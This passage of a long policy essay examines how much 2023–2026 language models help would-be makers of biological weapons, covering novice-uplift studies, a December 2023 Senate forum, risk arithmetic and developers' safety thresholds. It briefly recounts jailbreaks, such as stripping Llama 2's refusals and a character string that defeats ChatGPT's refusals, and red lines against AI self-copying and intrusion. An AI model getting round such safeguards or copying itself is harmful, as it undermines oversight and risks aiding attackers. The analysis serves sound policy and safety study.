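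Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of comparison in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 of them access to the internet alone, and 77 access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory, without instruction, on harmless tasks chosen to resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

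Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was well within the range of chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, so it was a better example for Zuckerberg to choose in September 2023 than it had seemed.

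When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of about 40 per cent with the models and 19 per cent without. Far fewer people in either group completed the core tasks, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

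A study of work done entirely on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

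Zhang and colleagues had a smaller sample, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online. But the two studies used models of about the same age, so newer technology can't explain the difference in results. The more likely reason is that models in mid-2025 could help a novice answer a hard biology question much more than they could help one carry out an unfamiliar procedure by hand.

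### How the forecast has fared

Casagrande was right that models would become more capable, but he probably expected it too soon. He had predicted that, unless someone prevented it, the models of 2024 would make few enough errors to support a scientific programme with many steps. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues still found that models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. By then, however, models were clearly giving the help he had predicted with the computer-based problems.

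The developers' own findings grew more worrying in 2026. In June Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the version after that, again describes the model's biology skills as advanced enough for someone to misuse in making dangerous weapons.

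These are a company's judgments about its own products, and outsiders can't fully check them. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, objected that the human testing may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It was questioning Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of the higher threshold, so if MCNAIR is right, the danger could be greater than the company thinks. Anthropic has at least acted as if it believes its warnings. It launched Fable 5, a model for general release, with almost all biology questions blocked, which presumably cost it some business among biologists.

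Amodei's July 2023 forecast pointed to a date between mid-2025 and mid-2026. That now looks closer than Casagrande's "next year", although Anthropic reported in 2026 that the models give meaningful help and did not say that they supply everything an attacker lacks.

### Why results from mid-2025 do not settle the question

The participants in the laboratory trial finished work in August 2025. By December 2026 the models they had used were several generations old, and there is direct evidence that this matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with choosing DNA fragments, which is done on a computer before any lab work.

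In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. After also excluding people who chose an unsuitable method, they found that only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed. The 12 successes were 41 per cent of this group, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. People who planned well may also have had better practical skills, so the higher figure could overstate how well the others would have done with a sound plan. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain a good part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill.

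Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore likely show a larger effect, but these findings do not measure one. People would still have to do the laboratory work, and participants in the original trial did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much protection the difficulty of that practical work provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, and that governments would therefore be unwise to rely on an attacker's inexperience. Hong and colleagues' results lend this some support, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which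 the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks, so the practical barrier had not disappeared.

A trial with beginners also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Casagrande made a similar point in 2023 when he described what the models could offer an experienced scientist. The concern became less hypothetical in September 2026, when Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026).

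Question-and-answer tests like Gryphon's can be run on new models much faster than an eight-week trial, but they become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish new models well from older ones. Where progress could still be measured, recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real danger. Developers have responded with harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model had to predict the results of unpublished experiments, and another in which it ran a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests show what a model can do by itself but, like Gryphon's rubric, don't measure how much it helps a person.

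Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. Even a repeat of their study with current models would not show how success in a laboratory affects the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement with AI.

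## The December 2023 dispute over how much AI adds to the weapons risk

The participants in the December risk session disagreed more about how to treat a danger that nobody had measured properly than about what the models of 2023 could do. Casagrande had test results, but most of the others who wrote about weapons relied on analogies, rough calculations or the pace of progress. Some were mainly worried about AI escaping human control.

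### How the session went

In his prepared opening, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) planned to lead the hour on risks with Todd Young and leave the hour on solutions to Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich. He asked about a "deadly novel pathogen" and, in the same question, whether AI could surpass the smartest humans, which is a separate problem. He also asked his guests for new metaphors because he was tired of hearing AI compared to electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons.

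His poll on the probability of doom took the discussion further from weapons. Miller reports that each participant had thirty seconds to give one figure for doom and one for hope. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), the answers varied widely and some participants declined to answer. Bourgon's figure was in the double digits. Russell told Miller that doom was "a decision problem" and that people were not "just trying to predict the weather".

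Schumer had asked only about artificial general intelligence, so a low figure did not mean that a participant was unconcerned about weapons. For example, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, called the chance of AI wiping out humanity by accident "vanishingly small" in a letter to readers the following week, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). But he thought the main doomsday risk that deserved more study was that someone would use AI to do harm on purpose, and his example was a biological weapon.

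Schumer finished with four points he thought everyone could agree on, published as *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023). He said that AI could do great good or great harm; that competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies became more open; that the country needed guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from racing to the bottom; and that the government should support research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. He did not mention weapons in any of the four points. He may have drafted them beforehand, in which case they reflect his priorities more than the participants' conclusions.

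Afterwards Schumer told reporters that some participants had been less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected. Young said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* that there were "many gradations in between" doomsday and no doomsday, and that Congress needed a method for telling them apart.

### Measuring from a baseline

Alexander Titus, who was also in the room, had thought about such a method. He served with Young on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had created, and led a group at the University of Southern California that builds tests of what AI can do in the life sciences. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023), he concentrated on biological weapons and asked how much AI raised the risk above its existing level.

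Titus had spoken to many people who were red-teaming models for help with such weapons. Every assessment he had seen indicated that the models could pull together information an attacker might find useful. He always asked how much of that information was already on the internet, and as far as he knew, nobody had compared the two. Casagrande described such a comparison, the RAND planning exercise, to the same session, but RAND had not yet published it, so Titus may well not have known about it.

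Titus also wanted senators to treat chatbots and biological design tools separately. The open internet is a sensible baseline for a chatbot, but not for a design tool that might produce something new. For design tools, he proposed measuring how well they generate completely new genetic sequences, as opposed to improving known ones. He wanted to know, too, whether AI-designed sequences get past synthesis screening more easily than those designed by an expert.

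Titus wrote that it would be evidence of real risk if a model could generate a pathogen with a trait never seen in nature and experiments confirmed the trait. This would be difficult to test because someone would have to make the pathogen. Researchers would have to use harmless stand-ins instead and accept a less certain answer, as Hong and colleagues later did in their laboratory trial.

Titus was as worried about false alarms as about missed dangers. If Congress restricted AI in biology because of a risk that turned out to be small, he argued, people would die waiting for drugs and go hungry because food production had stalled. He called this a doomsday scenario too, and one that people rarely discussed. He did not estimate the harm from either mistake, and the two are hard to compare because slower drug development would harm many people fairly predictably, while a biological attack is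 unlikely but could kill millions. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the rule, since limits on a few models trained on dangerous viruses would hold back medicine much less than limits on all AI in biology.

To weigh these drawbacks, Titus recommended *violet teaming*, an extension of red-teaming that brings economists, ethicists, doctors, drug developers and patients into a discussion that AI developers and biosecurity specialists had dominated. The teams would also look for ways to use the technology against the threat, such as automated laboratories that could respond quickly to a new disease. A broader group would probably be better at judging the drawbacks of a restriction, but it would not be better at judging how much a model helps an attacker, because that takes experiments.

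### How much time AI could save an attacker

Ng thought AI would make a biological weapon somewhat easier to build, as a search engine or a word processor would. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he pointed out that ChatGPT will tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal (find a good coach, pick the right sport and train hard), but winning one is still very difficult. Most of the biologists he asked seemed to think that making a biological weapon would be hard even with AI, though he did not say how many he had asked or what they worked on.

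The analogy is weaker than it looks, because athletes compete for a fixed number of medals and advice that improves all of them equally produces no extra winners. Would-be attackers do not compete with one another, so advice that makes all of them more capable could well produce more successful attacks.

In his letter Ng made the argument more precise with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, used it in the 1960s to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only so far: some of the work cannot be shared out, and that part soon dominates the running time. If a step takes a share *p* of the total effort, and a tool makes that step *s* times faster, the whole task becomes

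1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Ng took a step that uses 10 per cent of the effort. A tool that doubles the speed of that step makes the whole project only about 1.05 times faster. Even a tool that removes the step altogether leaves 90 per cent of the work, so the project goes only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times faster. An attack that would have taken 100 weeks would take 90.

The 10 per cent was hypothetical, and the estimated speed-up depends heavily on it. A tool that removed half the work would double the speed, and one that removed nine-tenths would make the project ten times faster. Casagrande had found that models gave useful information at every stage of making a weapon, which suggests that AI could assist with more than one small step. But much of the effort is laboratory work that a chatbot cannot do. Ng said he had seen no evidence that AI would have a huge effect on the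 efficiency of the entire process, and as of December 2023 none had been published.

### When the obstacle is failure

Amdahl's law is about time, and using it here assumes that the attacker will eventually finish every step. That may fairly describe a well-funded team of scientists, but a novice might fail at a step and never get further. For a novice, it makes more sense to multiply the chances of success at each step to get the chance that the whole project succeeds.

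Suppose a novice has a 10 per cent chance of getting one difficult step right and a 20 per cent chance of completing all the other steps. AI raises the first figure to 90 per cent and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose also that the difficult step takes a tenth of the effort, as in Ng's example, and that AI removes that effort. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates of any real weapon or model.

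| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole project | 100 weeks | 90 weeks | 1.11 times faster |
| Chance of success at the difficult step | 10% | 90% | 9 times higher |
| Chance of success at all other steps | 20% | 20% | none |
| Chance of success overall | 2% | 18% | 9 times higher |

The same help that saves a tenth of the time makes success nine times as likely. The factor would be nine for any nonzero chance of success at the other steps, as long as AI did not change that chance.

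Ng had recommended this method to the senators himself. In his written statement he proposed listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the probabilities. He tried this on a scenario in which AI takes over and exterminates humanity, and got a chance of one in ten million over a century. He wanted researchers to do the same for biological weapons, where the result can depend strongly on a single step, but he did not offer any numbers.

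The ninefold figure is based on a novice who gets only one attempt. Someone who could make ten independent attempts and recognize when one had worked would get past the difficult step about 65 per cent of the time without AI. Help from AI could then multiply the overall chance of success by only about one and a half, and its main benefit would be to save time, as Ng supposed. AI therefore improves the chance of success most when materials are scarce, when each attempt risks discovery, or when a beginner cannot tell a failed attempt from a successful one.

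The risk can also remain small after a large relative increase. If the overall chance of success starts at two in a million, multiplying it by nine raises it to eighteen in a million. If another step stays impossible, for example because no supplier will sell the attacker the necessary DNA, the attack fails with or without AI. Ng could accept the arithmetic and still think an attack very unlikely.

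No one has measured an effect as large as the one in the example. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people with AI models were about 1.25 times as likely to grow cells as those without, and even that difference could have been due to chance. But if AI made each of five steps 1.25 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about three times as likely to succeed. So Ng could be right that AI helps "marginally with a subset of steps", and the combined effect could still be considerable.

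The difference between saving time and preventing failure also matters for Ng's proposed early warning. He expected that before AI let a poorly funded terrorist group design dangerous organisms, it would let rich pharmaceutical companies produce many cures quickly and cheaply. But these companies already employ people who can do each step, so they gain mostly in speed, and they must test every drug in trials for years before anyone can call it a cure. AI could help a novice most with a step that no company finds difficult, so the cures might come too late to serve as a warning.

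### Whether the fears were overstated

Ng ran his own experiment, in which he gave GPT-4 a software function and told it that the function would start a global thermonuclear war. He then asked the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans were their biggest cause. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the function and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. This is mild evidence against one kind of accident, in which a model pursues a harmless goal by catastrophic means. The experiment did not test misuse, because Ng never asked for help with building a weapon and the model had its safeguards in place.

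Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was also mostly concerned with exaggerated claims about very powerful AI. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she listed three ways "God-like AI" could hypothetically cause an existential disaster: by accident, through misuse or by destabilizing the world around it. Her example of misuse was an attacker getting language models to reveal how to design new pathogens, and her example of destabilization was AI that can identify or assess a rival's retaliatory forces. If an enemy might find and destroy a country's nuclear weapons, that country could be tempted to fire them first in a crisis.

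Omaar compared warnings about AI to earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research over that fear. The comparison works better for runaway superintelligence than for weapons, because a terrorist might download an AI model and modify it, which was not a concern with the collider. Physicists also had a natural baseline for judging the collider's safety, since cosmic rays with more energy than it could produce had been striking the Earth for billions of years. Omaar still wrote that policymakers could not know which experts were right and should try to understand the possible threats better.

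Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more dismissive. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he complained that people who predicted the end of humanity often offered "minimal or no data". He thought their warnings would lead to rules that damaged open-source AI and drew attention away from real problems such as cybersecurity and consumer data protection. He never mentioned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. His demand for data was fair, and Casagrande had brought some on biological weapons to the same session.

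Casado was also careless with evidence when he told the senators that the AI industry had solved the "black box" problem, meaning that developers could now explain how their models reach an answer. Three other participants contradicted him in statements written for the same session. Russell called the internal workings of these systems a mystery, Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, wrote that nobody had any real understanding of them, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described reverse-engineering them as a very difficult problem on which his company had made progress. The error matters for weapons risk because a developer who cannot see what a model has learned has to find its dangerous knowledge by questioning the model, and may miss some.

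Casado and Ng both repeated the familiar charge that large companies stood to gain from the alarm. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected this theory when it came up. Large AI companies might profit from strict rules, and investors in small ones from lax rules, but these interests don't affect how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

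In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) answered the argument about God-like AI with the example of a system that could design a lethal and highly contagious virus, which would be very dangerous "even if it struggled with other tasks." On this view, senators could worry about weapons without first settling whether machines would overtake people. Bengio did not claim that any existing system could design such a virus. He called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", but he was writing about the loss of control over AI, not about weapons.

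He did think that current safeguards would not stop a determined person. Researchers had removed the protections from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, he wrote, which supports what Harris had told the first forum about the cost. Others had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer requests it would normally refuse, including requests for instructions to build weapons. Neither result shows that the answers would have helped an attacker.

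In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell went further and listed biosecurity among the risks already appearing, citing two studies as evidence. In one, researchers easily repurposed an AI system built for drug discovery to propose thousands of new, highly toxic compounds. In the other, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology easily got detailed advice from language models on creating new pathogens, though the models were supposed to refuse.

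The first study deserves more attention than it received, since almost everything else the participants wrote about weapons concerned biology. It shows that a design tool can be as good at finding poisons as at avoiding them. But to turn a proposed molecule into a weapon, someone has to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients and survive the process. Existing nerve agents are already extremely lethal, so a new one may add little unless it is easier to make or harder to detect. Going by Russell's description, the second study had no group of students working without the models, which is the weakness Titus complained about.

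Russell also had a partial answer to Ng's point about laboratory work. He wrote that AI systems do not need bodies to get physical work done, because they can already send email, buy services such as DNA synthesis and hire people for any task. He was describing systems that act on their own, but the argument applies equally to a person who uses one to find contractors. It is less convincing for weapons than for ordinary business, because any supplier or contractor might become suspicious. Russell also mentioned that AI might bring about nuclear war through politics, since public opinion could drift towards conflict if hundreds of millions of people talked to chatbots that were hostile to China.

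The two participants from leading AI developers took positions between these camps. Kaplan (2023) wrote in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that Anthropic did not believe the systems available in 2023 were an "imminent concern", but the company counted the use of AI by terrorists or states to create biological weapons among the catastrophic risks it was preparing for. OpenAI had made CBRN threats one of four priority areas for its new Preparedness team. The team's head, Mądry (2023), wrote in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* that he wanted to move beyond "hypothetical scenarios" to measurements and predictions based on data. Even Bourgon, who expected smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction unless researchers first learned to control it, wrote that existing systems did not threaten humanity's existence.

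Much of the dispute was therefore about the burden of proof. Ng and Casado wanted evidence of danger before the government regulated the technology itself, while Bengio and Russell wanted developers of the most powerful systems to provide evidence of safety first. Bengio argued that the timing was uncertain and the harm could be drastic, so waiting for proof might mean acting too late. That reasoning is stronger for open-weight models than for models that a company can still restrict when the evidence changes.

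### Present harms and the senators' summary

Other participants thought Congress was looking too far ahead. Okezue Bell, president of Fidutam, a civil-society group for responsible technology, told Miller that one of the most contentious topics was whether artificial general intelligence should be the main doomsday scenario. He said many in the room had argued that dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. His own group feared that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into something much larger. Janet Haven, who directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, also took part.

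This approach would only partly work as a way to reduce the risk from weapons. An agency that audits AI systems for discrimination learns to get information from companies, hire technical staff and enforce rules, and it could use those skills to oversee tests for dangerous knowledge. But it would not learn virology, and work on disinformation would not lead it to check who is ordering DNA. Virology expertise and checks on DNA orders would need separate staff and funding.

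In their summary of the session, the senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group attributed this argument to several unnamed participants, who said that work on short-term issues would provide "better standing and infrastructure" for dealing with long-term ones. The senators recorded wide disagreement about catastrophe, but agreement on more research and on the standard baselines that Titus had urged. They did not record what those baselines should measure or who should set them.

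## The safeguards proposed at the December 2023 session

Most participants who proposed remedies in December were addressing AI in general, and few explained how their proposals would stop someone from making a weapon. Kaplan and Mądry described limits their companies had set for themselves. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon wanted the government to set the limits, while Ng and Titus preferred to control particular things an attacker would need.

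### Limits the companies set for themselves

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Kaplan explained it, the policy sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use to decide how strictly to contain dangerous germs. The more damage a model could do, the tighter the security and the stronger the evidence of safety the policy required. It covered both deliberate misuse and models that act destructively on their own. Kaplan saw no imminent concern in the systems of 2023, so the stricter levels were meant for models that did not exist yet.

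Kaplan wrote that Anthropic's policy also "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's models improved faster than its precautions. He thought this would push the company to solve safety problems quickly, since it could not train its next model until it had. He hoped other companies would adopt similar policies and compete to be the safest, and that legislators would treat the policies as a trial run for regulation.

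OpenAI was still drafting its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told the senators that the framework would set thresholds for changing how the company secured, developed and released its models. OpenAI would track and forecast CBRN threats and its three other priority risks so that safeguards were ready in time. Three days later, in a talk published as *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said the framework would cover when to stop releasing a model and when to stop developing it. An audience member objected that the advisory body guiding these decisions would consist entirely of OpenAI employees. Mądry replied that the company also took outside advice and was helping to build a community of independent auditors, but he did not offer outsiders a vote.

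Thresholds like these suit weapons risk fairly well because they depend on what a model can do. They would apply to a small model with dangerous skills but not to a large, harmless one. But they rely on good tests and honest reporting, and both schemes left these to the company. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, both of which a real attacker would probably try. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

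Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, named Anthropic's policy as an example of a voluntary scheme that would not be enough. He argued that the rapidly rising value of AI companies gave them an almost irresistible reason to keep building more capable models even when the risks were severe.

### What the companies did at the thresholds

The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons, though it had not established that the model could. OpenAI did much the same in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe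 harm. Both companies took precautions without proof of the danger, which is closer to the burden of proof that Bengio wanted than to the one that Ng and Casado wanted.

Anthropic had outlined its new safeguards in October 2024. Separate AI models, called classifiers, would read each question and score each answer as the main model wrote it, so the company could step in at once. Slower checks would look for suspicious conversations afterwards, and staff would quickly block any new trick for getting past the filters. Customers Anthropic had vetted could have looser settings. These safeguards run on the company's servers, so users cannot train them away as Harris said his team had done with the refusals in Llama 2. For the same reason, they offer no protection once someone has a copy of the model's weights.

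Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed what the third level required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required security at that level to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. In the change log of a later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argued that the main CBRN danger was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. The argument is reasonable, but a rule that a company can loosen the week before it applies does not bind the company as a law would.

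The larger retreat came in February 2026. Until then, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had been committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not happened yet. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Kaplan's hope that companies would compete to be safest had depended on each of them keeping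 its commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model when the company has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both promises apply only to models that can replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that could design a new pathogen would not trigger either promise unless it could also do one of those things. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

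For weapons, the July 2026 policy has two thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models:

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| What it does for them | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
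| What Anthropic plans to do | Keep or improve its 2025 safeguards | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes |
| What it wants every leading developer to show | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Well-funded attackers do not either, even if they try to steal the weights |

For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. This baseline is sensible because if the company compared each model only with its predecessor, each increase could look small while the total grew very large.

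These thresholds mostly no longer cover nuclear weapons. Anthropic's two thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the corresponding category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is now "Biological and Chemical". All four kinds remain in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

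### How the thresholds stood in late 2026

Anthropic has not yet judged any Mythos model to have reached CB-2, and its judgments on this are becoming hard to check. On 26 May 2026, it reworded the CB-2 threshold, saying the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it launched Mythos 5 and found, with less confidence than for earlier models, that it fell short of the threshold. The rewording may not have affected that finding, but the timing is a reason for suspicion.

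Results for Mythos 5.2, released in November, show how much discretion remains. Participants used the model on two projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people on the first project and 14 of the 16 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Participants were also guessing what they could have done alone, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

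Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes these results, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted. He also doubted that its method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. OpenAI's thresholds are similarly unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry does not specify whether a model must enable all novices to create a threat or only one in ten thousand. Mądry had promised the senators measurements in place of hypothetical scenarios, and the companies now have many, but they have not said which results they would act on.

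The safeguards have been more concrete, and Anthropic has had to adjust them in public. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and passed questions on some topics to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this affected under 5 per cent of sessions on average, and the filters would catch some harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce these false alarms, but kept them for work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Titus had warned the senators about this kind of problem. It lasted about two months in this case, and a company can reverse a filter far more easily than Congress can amend a law.

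By November, Anthropic was offering the filtered model, Fable 5.2, to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a verification programme for these applicants. Such vetting lets scientists work, but it would not stop an attacker with a respectable laboratory job.

OpenAI's framework also remains in use. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, but the announcement concerned cyberattacks, not biology.

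Kaplan's other hope, that company policies would serve as a model for regulation, has fared better. GovAI credits those policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Making developers prove that their systems are safe

Bengio wanted a regulator to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, as regulators do with a new drug. Developers would have to show that such a system was safe before they fully trained it, and again before they released it. The regulator would keep a register of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, and it could halt the work and decide whether a developer could publish a model's weights. The power over publishing weights bears most directly on weapons, since Bengio feared that terrorists would misuse the most capable models if anyone could download them.

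Russell put the burden on developers in the same way, citing the rules for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Because "safe" is too vague to enforce, he proposed starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour. His examples of "red lines" were a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, revealing classified national security information, and defaming real people. He did not include help with a biological weapon, although he had listed biosecurity first among the new risks. The rule on classified information would cover secret weapon designs, but not a dangerous method a model pieced together from published research. Russell acknowledged that a system could pass all these tests and still do harm.

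Bourgon asked for a new office to license the most advanced AI development. Until it existed, he wanted companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had just announced. The institute would be able to stop a project if the results revealed a national security emergency. He also pointed out that Biden's executive order required companies to report their test results but was unclear about whether they had to run any tests, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. Bourgon did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but mandatory testing is the part of his plan that would do the most to address them.

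The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug company tests one product for a particular disease and can count how many patients recover, but a developer trying to prove that a model gives no dangerous help would have to cover anything anyone might ask. Even the 2025 laboratory trial could not rule out that the models had more than doubled a novice's chance of success at a typical task. On that evidence, a regulator would have approved the models if it required proof of danger but refused them if it required proof of safety. Developers could instead try to prove that their safeguards hold, which is roughly what Anthropic now recommends. But that is much harder for an open-weight model, so a strict rule might effectively ban publishing the most capable ones. Bengio would probably accept that, since he thought a regulator, not a chief executive, should make the decision.

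Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, opposed licensing because he thought it would let large companies "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also rejected computing power as a measure of danger and compared AI models to electric motors. He argued that a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower motor can both run machinery in a laboratory that makes a biological weapon, so the law should regulate weapons, not motors. He was right that computing power is a poor guide to danger, particularly for biological design tools, and Bengio called it only a proxy that regulators would have to keep updating. But governments already ban biological weapons, and people who make them in secret will not apply for approval and are harder to find than the companies that supply the tools and materials.

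Ng wanted the strictest rules for companies with the most users. That makes sense for disinformation, which does more harm the more people see it. But a single person could make a weapon, so a little-known model that people can download may be more dangerous than a popular chatbot whose owner watches for misuse. Despite these differences, Ng and Bourgon both wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for the government. Bourgon wanted NIST to support tests for dangerous abilities, and Ng wanted it to estimate how likely each route to catastrophe was.

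### Off-switches, chips and treaties

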